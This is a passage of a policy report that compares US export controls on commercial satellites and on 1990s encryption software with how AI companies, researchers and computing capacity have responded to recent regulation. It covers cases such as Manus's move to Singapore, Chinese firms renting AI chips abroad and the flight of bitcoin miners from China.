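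Customers could choose another supplier much more easily. The Canadian Space Agency cancelled a $75 million contract with an American company because of the export rules and gave the work to an Italian one. A Singapore company dropped plans to buy two satellites from Hughes for $450 million after the State Department objected to a Chinese launch. The Space Review reports that Telesat Canada and Arabsat also chose the European manufacturer Astrium, at least partly because they were tired of licensing or feared delays. Even Intelsat, a US-based operator, said it would pay slightly more for a non-American satellite because it had trouble getting basic information from American bidders.

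The resulting European sales displaced American ones without companies relocating. Leakage was probably close to complete for these lost sales, because an operator that rejected an American satellite still needed one from elsewhere.

The French manufacturer Alcatel announced in 2002 that it would build satellites without any parts subject to ITAR. It launched the first on a Chinese rocket in April 2005. Its customers could use cheap Chinese launches, which the United States did not allow for satellites with American parts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that Chinese launch prices were up to 40% below those of Western competitors. The Paris-based operator Eutelsat later ordered two satellites without American parts from Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business.

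American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed European firms to find non-American suppliers and had paid to develop competing products. In one reported case, a European manufacturer redesigned a star tracker, an instrument that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing, to replace American components with French ones. Any control on components, including American controls on AI chips, gives foreign manufacturers a similar incentive to find or develop substitutes.

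According to The Space Review, Alcatel benefited more than any other company from the American rules, and its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The ITAR-free satellites can't explain much of that rise, because Alcatel announced them only in 2002 and the first was not launched until 2005. Alcatel may still have gained from customers who wanted to avoid American manufacturers but would accept a few American parts.

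Colin Paynter, an Astrium executive, told Via Satellite in 2011 that ITAR-free satellites, which avoided American parts altogether, were a niche product and that building them meant a trade-off in quality. Thales had scrapped its entire ITAR-free range by 2013. A State Department investigation found that Thales's most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, had never been ITAR-free, because some American suppliers had sold Thales parts without obtaining the required licences.

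### Other reasons for the decline

The State Department said at the time that American companies were losing business because of stronger competition and technical faults in their satellites, as well as licensing. European governments were promoting their manufacturers heavily, and the Los Angeles Times reported a marked improvement in the quality and price of European satellites. European companies had introduced three new basic satellite designs in the five years before the Air Force Research Laboratory's study, while American companies had introduced none since 1999. The laboratory noted that European governments, unlike the American government, invested directly in the commercial side of their satellite companies.

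The effect of the technical faults is harder to judge. Customers worried about reliability would have had good reason to choose a European satellite under any licensing system, but the State Department's explanation doesn't distinguish them from customers who disliked the paperwork.

Demand for commercial satellites also collapsed in the early 2000s, when the telecommunications boom ended and Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt. Mahon blames the controls for the troubles of Boeing's satellite business, which delivered 11 satellites in 2000 and only five in 2003. But he also says production of commercial spacecraft fell from 25 a year in the late 1990s to as few as 10 in 2003. If those are worldwide totals, Boeing's deliveries fell slightly less than the market did, and the controls may not have caused any of its decline.

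Falling demand could have lowered the American share only if it hurt American manufacturers more than European ones. It probably did, because American companies had built most of the low-orbit satellites. When government satellites are included, world revenue from building satellites stayed at roughly $10 billion a year from 1996 to 2006. American companies' revenue fell from $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion a year over the same period, and foreign companies gained most of the difference.

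Clinton's order and the 1998 law transferred jurisdiction over satellites but not rockets, yet American rockets lost market share more steeply than American satellite makers did. The rockets' share of the international commercial market fell from 40% in 1996–2000 to 20% in 2002–2006. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributed the fall to price competition and the end of the launches for satellite-telephone companies. This suggests that American space companies would have lost market share even without the 1998 law, although the comparison is imperfect because ITAR also made it harder for American satellite makers to share information with foreign launch companies.

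Hoffner raises two further objections to the industry's account. American companies dominated the market in the 1980s and early 1990s, when ITAR also applied to their satellites. By 2013, while ITAR still applied, the American share of manufacturing revenue had risen to 69%, higher than before the law.

ITAR alone didn't drive customers away when American companies dominated the market, but customers had fewer good alternatives then. A Canadian operator in 1985 might have put up with months of paperwork because no European company could build what it wanted. By 2000, it could buy from Astrium or Alcatel.

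The 2013 figure is strong evidence against permanent damage, but it doesn't show that commercial customers came back. The revenue series includes satellites sold to governments, so a few expensive American military satellites could raise the American share without any foreign sales. The earlier fall from 63% to 41% has the same problem, so neither it nor the 2013 figure is a good measure of how the controls affected exports.

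The best evidence of harm therefore comes from particular customers. Between 1999 and 2006, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to the American rules and ordered more than six from European and Israeli companies. Several Canadian, Arab and international buyers gave licensing as a reason for buying elsewhere. Together these cases amount to perhaps a dozen or two satellites over several years, a serious loss in a market this small but probably well under half of the total decline.

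### Whether the controls protected national security

Congress wanted to stop American companies from helping China improve its missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times, later reports refuted claims that China had significantly improved its nuclear weapons with material from satellite makers or spies. The danger that led to the law may therefore have been smaller than Congress believed, although sharing rocket data without a licence was still a violation.

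Most of the licensing effort went into exports that posed little threat. About 73% of American space exports by value went to allied countries, and State Department denials for those countries made up at most a third of one percent of all licence applications. David Garner, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped design the rules, said in 2007 that they were damaging American industry with no corresponding benefit to national security. He said the people who worked on the rules had never intended to treat almost all satellites and components as arms.

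China continued to develop its own satellites. It launched a test satellite for its BeiDou navigation system in 2000 and sold communications satellites to Nigeria and Venezuela. China might have advanced faster with American help, so this progress doesn't show that the controls failed. Judging their effect would require knowing how much they slowed China down, and Hoffner recommends research on that question.

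The most thorough official review was the *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), by the Departments of Defense and State. Officials reviewed each technology individually, according to the Department of Defense's *Report Urges Lifting Some Satellite Export Controls*. beSpacific's *DOD Announces Release of Report* quotes their conclusion that most communications satellites and less capable Earth-observation satellites could return to Commerce Department control "without harm to national security". Satellites with classified or highly advanced equipment would stay under the State Department.

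That conclusion applies to the extra burden of ITAR, not to the restrictions on China, which the reviewers wanted to keep. Even the industry agreed that some equipment in commercial satellites, including radiation-hardened chips and encryption devices, deserved military controls. The controls on sales to allies seem to have added little or no security, while the value of those on China remains unknown.

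### Effects on universities

ITAR treats explaining controlled technical data to most foreigners as an export, even inside the United States. The rule exempts American citizens, permanent residents (unless they work for a foreign company or government) and people with political asylum, but not foreign students on temporary visas. A university could therefore need a licence before one of these students worked on a research satellite.

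Stanford planned to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket, but the State Department insisted on an export licence. Stanford dropped the plan because it would have had to register as an arms exporter. Officials at the University of California said they had declined or abandoned many aerospace research contracts that restricted foreign participants or travel by American scientists. These restrictions conflicted with the university's commitments to openness and nondiscrimination.

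A workshop of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, discussed the problem in September 2007. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' summary of the workshop report, foreign researchers found working with Americans less and less attractive because they didn't want to be subject to American rules. The United States can also lose research this way without anyone moving, since a European team can choose a Japanese partner just as an operator can choose a French satellite.

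Companies had similar trouble with foreign engineers. One large manufacturer told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it no longer hired foreign nationals. Another said each one required a licence, special training, changes to buildings and computer networks, and an escort. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, claimed in 2010 that ITAR-free products were drawing some of the best scientists and engineers overseas. Some may well have gone, but nobody seems to have counted them, and employment at the surveyed American space companies grew by 22% between 2003 and 2006.

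### The return to Commerce control in 2014

The Clinton administration introduced 17 measures in 2000 to speed up arms licensing, especially for allies. Bills in 2000 and 2001 to return communications satellites to the Commerce Department failed. Congress allowed the transfer in its defence authorization act for fiscal 2013, and most commercial satellites and their parts moved back to Commerce control in November 2014.

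The ban on exports to China remained in place. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who oversaw the change, said in 2016 that Congress had made this a condition of the change. No American part could go to China, however minor, even inside a foreign satellite. Sales to allies became simpler, but a European manufacturer that wanted a Chinese customer or a Chinese launch still had to avoid American components. In 2020 Hoffner reported that American space companies still couldn't do business in China, which had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites.

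Few people expected the reform to bring customers back quickly. William Reinsch, a former Commerce official, told Via Satellite in 2011 that the loss of market share was permanent. Jeff Foust, an analyst at Futron, put the American share at just above 50% and expected no quick increase, though he thought simpler licensing could help small suppliers.

If Hoffner's revenue figures are right, the American share recovered within two years of that interview, before the reform took effect, so the reform can't have caused the recovery. Its effect would have appeared later, because a satellite ordered after November 2014 would usually count as revenue in 2016 or 2017.

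Market share has since become an even worse measure of the effects of export rules. By 2020, about 2,200 satellites were in operation, and 16 companies around the world planned to launch up to 20,000 within a decade. A single American company building satellites for its own network could greatly raise the American share without winning back any foreign customer. A better test would compare the suppliers that operators outside the United States and China chose for large communications satellites before and after 2014.

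## United States export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

For most of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its sale abroad. Software is easier to move than a satellite factory, because anyone can copy a program for almost nothing, and a good programmer can write a new one from a published description. AI algorithms are similarly easy to move, so encryption is probably the closest precedent for restricting them. By 1999, companies in 35 other countries made encryption products, and a few American firms had turned to foreign programmers for software they couldn't export. But several leading American companies sold weaker encryption instead. The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption, although nobody knows by how long.

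### What the rules covered

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, worried that widespread encryption would reduce how much it could read. In the 1970s the government sought legal control over research on cryptography, the science of codes. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), it failed because the committee that studied the problem proposed only that authors voluntarily submit their papers to the NSA. The government could still restrict encryption products, and it did so through export rules.

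Encryption, like satellites, fell under ITAR, so exporters generally needed a State Department licence. A 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and the Californian company RSA Data Security created the main exception for ordinary software by making approval easy for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and 40 bits allow about 1.1 trillion. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. Trying every 40-bit key on that machine would have taken 15 days, and trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years. The council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought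 it was most likely a political compromise.

The rules were looser for banks, the foreign offices of American companies, and software that only checked a user's identity. They were stricter for source code, the human-readable form of a program, which usually stayed on the munitions list even when officials had cleared the finished product.

The controls also covered knowledge. According to the *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls*, an American could need permission to give foreigners technical assistance. A major bank told the council that a single US citizen working on its encryption software in England could make that software subject to US export controls. American programmers therefore couldn't escape the rules just by moving abroad.

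The government loosened the rules in stages:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | Easy approval for mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| Late 1996 | Commerce takes over most commercial encryption. Companies can export 56-bit products for two years if they promise to develop key recovery, which gives the authorities a way to obtain users' keys |
| Late 1998 | Commerce drops that condition for 56-bit products and allows stronger ones for some users, such as insurers and American companies' foreign subsidiaries |
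| January 2000 | Companies can export most products with keys of any length after a government review |

### Selling weaker software

The easiest response for software companies was to weaken the encryption in their products. Netscape put a 40-bit version of its web browser on the internet, where foreigners could download it, and sold a version with much stronger encryption in American shops. Most Americans used the weak version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American users could replace it, but the council expected that many wouldn't bother.

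American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. A second version with stronger encryption for the domestic market cost relatively little to write but much more to market and support, and selling it would reveal to foreign customers that theirs was worse. Some companies left encryption out altogether. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid trouble, even though the rules were supposed to allow identity checking.

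This made the restriction much broader than the law required. Americans could legally use encryption of any strength, but many ended up with the export version.

### Having the software written abroad

In May 1997 the computer maker Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company founded by former Soviet space scientists. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) reports that the product would use 128-bit keys, when the general export limit was still 40 bits. Elvis+ had based the software on a method Sun published two years earlier, and Sun said it had given the Russians no technical help. Sun could legally import the software for American customers and planned to supply everyone else through distributors in other countries, so that nothing would leave the United States.

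The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, called U.S. encryption policy "unworkable" and predicted that it would force American companies into foreign deals in a 1997 statement, *Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence that U.S. Encryption*.

But the product didn't appear that August as planned. *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, says the NSA had asked for the source code, and warns that the government might treat Sun's published method as an illegal export. The Commerce Department was still investigating in March 1998, according to a Wall Street Journal article that EKR (1998) reposted in *Sun to hold Elvis+ export*. Sun's lawyers had advised that it could go ahead without permission, but Sun, a major supplier to the American government, chose to wait. By then the manager behind the plan had resigned to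 start a Europe-based security company with the founder of Elvis+ and much of its development team.

Sun's plan depended on the government accepting that the Russians had worked alone, so a slow inquiry was enough to delay it. A company with no government contracts might have risked going ahead.

In January 1999, RSA announced a subsidiary in Brisbane that would sell encryption with keys of any length. American Banker's *Australia deal sets stage for RSA encryption parley* (1999) reports that the announcement followed months of talks with the Commerce Department. RSA hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two cryptographers in Australia who had already written a program for securing web connections, and built the subsidiary's first product on their code. The department approved the plan because the product would involve no American technology or personnel, according to a Wall Street Journal report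 summarized in Bellovin's *RSA's Australian deal* (1999).

Companies had been unsure whether this was legal. In a mailing-list post, Salz (1997) described an official legal opinion that the American rules covered wholly owned foreign subsidiaries. Broiles (1999) argued on the same list that the rules allowed offshore development as long as no Americans took part or helped. He believed RSA was copying an approach that Sun and another company, C2Net, had already used. His post is weak evidence about C2Net, and Sun's plan had stalled.

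RSA had also announced a partnership with the Chinese government in 1996 to fund Chinese government scientists developing encryption software. The National Research Council thought this software might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export from the United States.

All of these deals used programmers who were already abroad, so they involved regulatory arbitrage but little or no relocation. They worked only where foreigners had the necessary skills. RSA, for example, could set up in Brisbane because Young and Hudson didn't need American help.

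### Printing the code in a book

Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used keys far longer than the export rules permitted. A federal grand jury investigated the case for more than a year and then dropped it without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. Diffie and Landau note that the government didn't try to stop the publication.

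In 1994, US officials ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. Restricting the book's export would have raised a free-speech problem. Foreign readers could legally buy the book and scan the code into a computer, though this took some time.

### Counting foreign products

Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had been counting encryption products around the world since 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export*, updated the foreign part of its survey at George Washington University:

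| Outside the United States | December 1997 | May 1999 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| Products from Britain | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Companies making or distributing them | 474 | 512 |

At least 167 of the 805 products used strong algorithms, generally with keys of 112 bits or longer. Many others used 56-bit encryption, which was still stronger than the 40-bit American versions.

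These figures show that foreigners could get strong encryption, but not how many did, because a program counts the same whether it has ten users or ten million. The growth also partly reflects how hard people looked, since Hoffman and colleagues found the 149 additional products in three weeks and expected to find more with extra time. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, partly funded the survey.

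The National Research Council had been more sceptical about an earlier version of the survey. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained copies of fewer than 10% of them. The council's committee was able to find serious weaknesses just from the brochures and manuals of several foreign products, including a British one that accepted a single-character key. However, it had no reason to think comparable American products were any safer, and Hoffman and colleagues later judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be about the same.

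The committee also noted that most foreign encryption products were separate security programs that people had to find, install and learn. Very few foreign companies sold encryption as part of a popular word processor or operating system, so they hadn't replaced what American companies were holding back.

### How much of the supply the controls caused

The clearest case of displacement is Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. A presidential advisory subcommittee, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, reported in 1998 that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so the controls had helped it win a much larger business than encryption alone.

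Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that existed largely to make up for the 40-bit encryption in American browsers. Other companies used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica in Estonia promised "no 'political' restrictions on key lengths", and SSH in Finland listed freedom from American export rules as one of six reasons to buy its software.

But such advertising doesn't show that a company owed its existence to the controls. Sophos, in Britain, had entered data security in 1985, long before the web created a mass market. Swiss researchers had developed a 128-bit algorithm by the early 1990s. When the US government asked for designs for its next encryption standard in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the technology wasn't "slipping away from the United States", because the expertise already existed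 in many countries. Demand for secure email and online shopping was also growing everywhere.

Nobody seems to have estimated how many foreign products there would have been without the controls. Researchers could compare encryption products with products that only check identity, which American companies could export much more freely. If foreign companies' share grew in encryption but not in identity checking, the controls would be a likely cause. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because the controls also hurt identity-checking products such as Kerberos.

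Estimates of lost sales are too uncertain to be of much use. One survey found $160 million in known losses for 1993, while an industry group said $6–9 billion in revenue was at risk. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

### The case that the controls worked

Senior intelligence officials told the council that they expected encryption to spread eventually. They wanted to delay that spread, and the committee agreed that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world. American companies dominated the software market, and foreign companies had not supplied the encryption that the controls kept American companies from exporting.

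Diffie and Landau explain that an eavesdropper collecting large amounts of traffic has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. Encrypted messages stand out when few people encrypt, but once a few percent of all messages are encrypted, even weakly, sorting them becomes very difficult. The NSA could therefore benefit from keeping encryption out of everyday products even if determined users could download it.

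Diffie and Landau, who worked for Sun and opposed the controls, conceded that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They probably gave the controls too much credit, because few people outside governments wanted encryption for much of that time.

It is hard to say how much of the delay in the 1990s came from the controls. Encryption was uncommon inside the United States too, where it was legal, and the council blamed both export rules and a lack of interest in security. We can't use American demand to separate the two causes, because the controls had also weakened the products Americans bought.

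The delay also had little effect on the best-equipped targets, because major powers made their own encryption. The export rules left ordinary businesses, including American ones, with weaker protection against thieves and foreign spies. The council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended making 56-bit products easy for companies to export.

### Why the government gave way in 2000

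On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that export controls would largely stop depending on key length, and new rules followed on 14 January 2000. Companies still had to submit products for review, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the government kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies.

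Pressure from Congress was probably the most immediate reason the administration relaxed the controls. Earlier bills to loosen them had far too few votes to override a promised veto, but in 1999 one passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was heading for a floor vote. By changing the rules itself, the administration avoided a law that would have reduced its discretion. Vice President Al Gore, who announced the change, was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

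Industry's main argument was foreign availability, the claim that a control is pointless if customers can buy the same thing elsewhere. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) predicted that foreign researchers would gain further opportunities as patents on American algorithms expired. Sun Microsystems' *Sun Welcomes Deregulation of Encryption Exports* (1999) repeated the complaint that foreign competitors could generally export stronger products. Foreign availability is a good argument against trying to keep encryption from determined buyers, but a much weaker one against keeping it out of mass-market software, at least until foreign companies could compete in that market.

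Court rulings added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, claimed a free-speech right to publish encryption code online without a licence. He won in a federal district court and again on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The new rules then allowed the government to have the case declared moot. The government thus avoided a possible Supreme Court defeat, and there was no final ruling on whether export controls on code violate the First Amendment.

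Diffie and Landau also emphasize open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change. If an American group released an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. The military had its own reason to want looser rules. It hoped to save money by buying commercial software, and it needed that software to be secure.

In June 2000, European governments went further and announced the end of encryption controls for exports within the European Union and to close trading partners. The United States adopted similar rules the next month. Some American companies still found the approval process troublesome, according to eWeek's *Crypto Headache* (2001).

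RSA kept its Australian laboratory after the legal reason for it had mostly disappeared. Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market* cites Brisbane's reputation for security work and its university courses as reasons for the location.

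## How AI companies, researchers and computing have moved so far

No country has yet broadly restricted research on AI algorithms, so there is no direct test of whether such research would move abroad. AI companies have responded to narrower rules on privacy, investment and chip sales by threatening to leave, withholding products, changing their legal home and renting computers in other countries. Computing has moved the most so far. Chinese companies use American chips in foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia, while most of their researchers stay in China. No developer is publicly known to have moved its research because of the European Union's AI Act or an American state law.

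### Threats to leave and products withheld

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that the company could "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave" (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). He had also told Reuters he had heard that the draft was going to be "pulled back", so the threat looks more like bargaining than a plan. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September. It did most of its research in San Francisco, and leaving Europe would mainly have meant giving up European customers.

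SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. In August 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that the argument made no sense, because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so Kwon's prediction was never tested.

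California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with its RAISE Act. Both mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither bans any line of research, and both apply to companies based elsewhere, as the EU's AI Act does for models sold in Europe. A developer would therefore gain little by moving its laboratory, so the lack of departures is weak evidence about what would happen under a ban. Smaller responses, such as a company choosing another country for its next research team, would also be hard to detect.

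Companies have been much more willing to keep a product out of Europe for a while:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Missed the wide release of May 2023 and arrived that July | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in the United States in October 2024 and in the EU about five months later | Competition law |
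| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that can read images | The licence of September 2024 excluded developers based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable regulation |

The first three delays lasted two to nine months and concerned laws older than the AI Act. None of the four cases required anyone to move research. Meta ran a research laboratory in Paris while withholding its models from European developers.

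### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and controls. Although the order covered use of the chatbot rather than research, it let economists measure how quickly people get around a national rule.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries, measured by their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Data on Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, suggest that the use of tools to bypass the block rose significantly over the same period.

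Other studies found smaller or more mixed effects. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

Circumvention probably explains only part of the recovery. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, so programmers could switch to it without disguising their location. *Beyond Code* reports that searches for "VPN", a service that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and then returned to their earlier level, but those searches came from Italian internet users in general, not programmers specifically. Programmers who did use VPNs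 still had ChatGPT, so including them in a study of the ban makes losing it look less harmful than it was.

### Manus's move to Singapore and China's response

Manus, a company that started in China, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. In April 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, and in July the company moved to Singapore under pressure from the United States, according to Caixin Global (2026). American rules prevent investors from backing Chinese AI companies directly, according to The American Bazaar (2026), which calls such moves "Singapore-washing" because they let founders avoid scrutiny from both Washington and Beijing.

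Zhang (2026) describes how Manus re-incorporated in Singapore, moved its headquarters and core team there, and wound down its Chinese operations. Manus also stopped serving users in China, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

This seemed to work at first, when Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it would buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry began investigating the deal within weeks, and in March 2026 the authorities barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. On 27 April the country's main planning agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports. The agency also told the parties to undo the deal.

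The statement gave no detailed reasons. Jason Jia, a lawyer quoted by Caixin Global, thought that some of Manus's technology, such as software that learns users' preferences, fell under China's limits on technology exports. He also thought the move to Singapore helped trigger the case. If he is right, the company was still subject to Chinese law after re-incorporating abroad because its technology had come from China.

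Meta and Manus took months to separate. The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup* reports that they split their operations and stopped sharing data in May. Manus's founders and three earlier backers then bought the company back at the price Meta had paid. Regulators blocked an attempt to add new investors to the buy-back. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, took over Benchmark's former stake.

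Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September. Later that month it began hiring a team to build products for the Chinese market, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The published order had cancelled only the sale to Meta, an American company, but Manus was also returning to the Chinese market, which it had left a year earlier.

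Manus left China for American money and customers, not because of a restriction on research, and it doesn't train its own base models. The case is more useful as evidence of how much control a home country can keep after a company leaves. China could stop the sale partly because the founders were in the country when it acted. It wouldn't have that leverage over a team that had left for good.

### Training on rented chips abroad

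Many Chinese AI companies have moved their computing abroad while staying in China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and data centres in Southeast Asia have since rented increasing capacity to Chinese customers, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*. This was generally legal because the controls applied to shipments of chips and not to remote use, such as a company in Beijing logging in to a machine in Malaysia. American encryption companies had earlier used programmers abroad to get around export rules, whereas Chinese AI companies keep their programmers at home and use foreign machines.

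The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia three months earlier with suitcases full of hard drives holding the data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their newest models in Southeast Asia, while DeepSeek still trained in China on chips it had bought earlier. A year later, according to Tan (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

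The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that remote access to chips abroad would supply about 24% of China's AI computing by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three quarters of this foreign capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

Chinese companies would probably have rented some of the foreign capacity even without the controls, because Johor has fairly cheap electricity and good undersea cables, and ByteDance has many users outside China. The estimate is therefore not a leakage rate. It also covers computing in general, so it doesn't measure how much training has moved.

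Claims about particular models are harder to check. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies can't legally export to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or bought smuggled ones.

The United States loosened some of its controls on chip exports in 2026 and reaffirmed others. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider some chip exports to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Legal sales give Chinese companies less reason to rent chips abroad, although these sales didn't include the newest chips. At the end of May, BIS stressed in guidance (BIS,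 2026) that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even at a foreign site. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it could still rent them from another company.

BIS moved against renting on 16 November. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes a rule with two main parts:

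- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it supplies companies based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, with more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of combined processing power.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly.

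The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip in 2023. Developers use many times that number to train a leading AI system, so the rule should cover any large training run. But a few hundred chips are enough for many experiments on algorithms, and Chinese researchers can still rent that many without an American licence.

On 12 November, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure foreign capacity before the rule arrived, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days from the rule's start to get a licence. Business Standard gives the start date as 19 November, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027.

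Chinese companies could still get around the rule by leasing data centres in the United States, according to analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. This would at least keep the machines within reach of American inspectors. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so a customer might claim that its chips were for that purpose.

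On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips, to its trade blacklist along with six related entities, including Speedmatrix. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. In response, Malaysia's investment agency told data centres not to serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A property consultant in Johor told the newspaper that investors had become more selective but had not fled. It will take months to learn whether the training stops, returns to China on domestic chips, or moves to a country with looser enforcement.

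### How fast bitcoin miners left China

Renting is convenient partly because moving many machines is slow and expensive. The best evidence on how quickly hardware can move comes from bitcoin mining, in which specialized computers compete to earn new bitcoins by solving puzzles. China dominated the industry until its government announced a crackdown in late May 2021.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of the world hashrate, the combined number of guesses that all mining machines make per second. The Cryptonomist and Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) give most of these monthly figures:

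| Month | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2021 | 53% | 11% |
| March 2021 | 49% | 16% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 17% |
| May 2021 | 44% | 17% |
| June 2021 | 34% | 22% |
| July 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35% |
| January 2022 | 21% | 38% |

China's share of mining was falling long before the ban. It was 75.5% in September 2019, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. But Michel Rauchs, who led the Cambridge work, told Business Insider that Chinese mining had stayed roughly level in absolute terms while new machines went to other countries. Only the fall after May 2021 reflects machines that miners switched off or moved.

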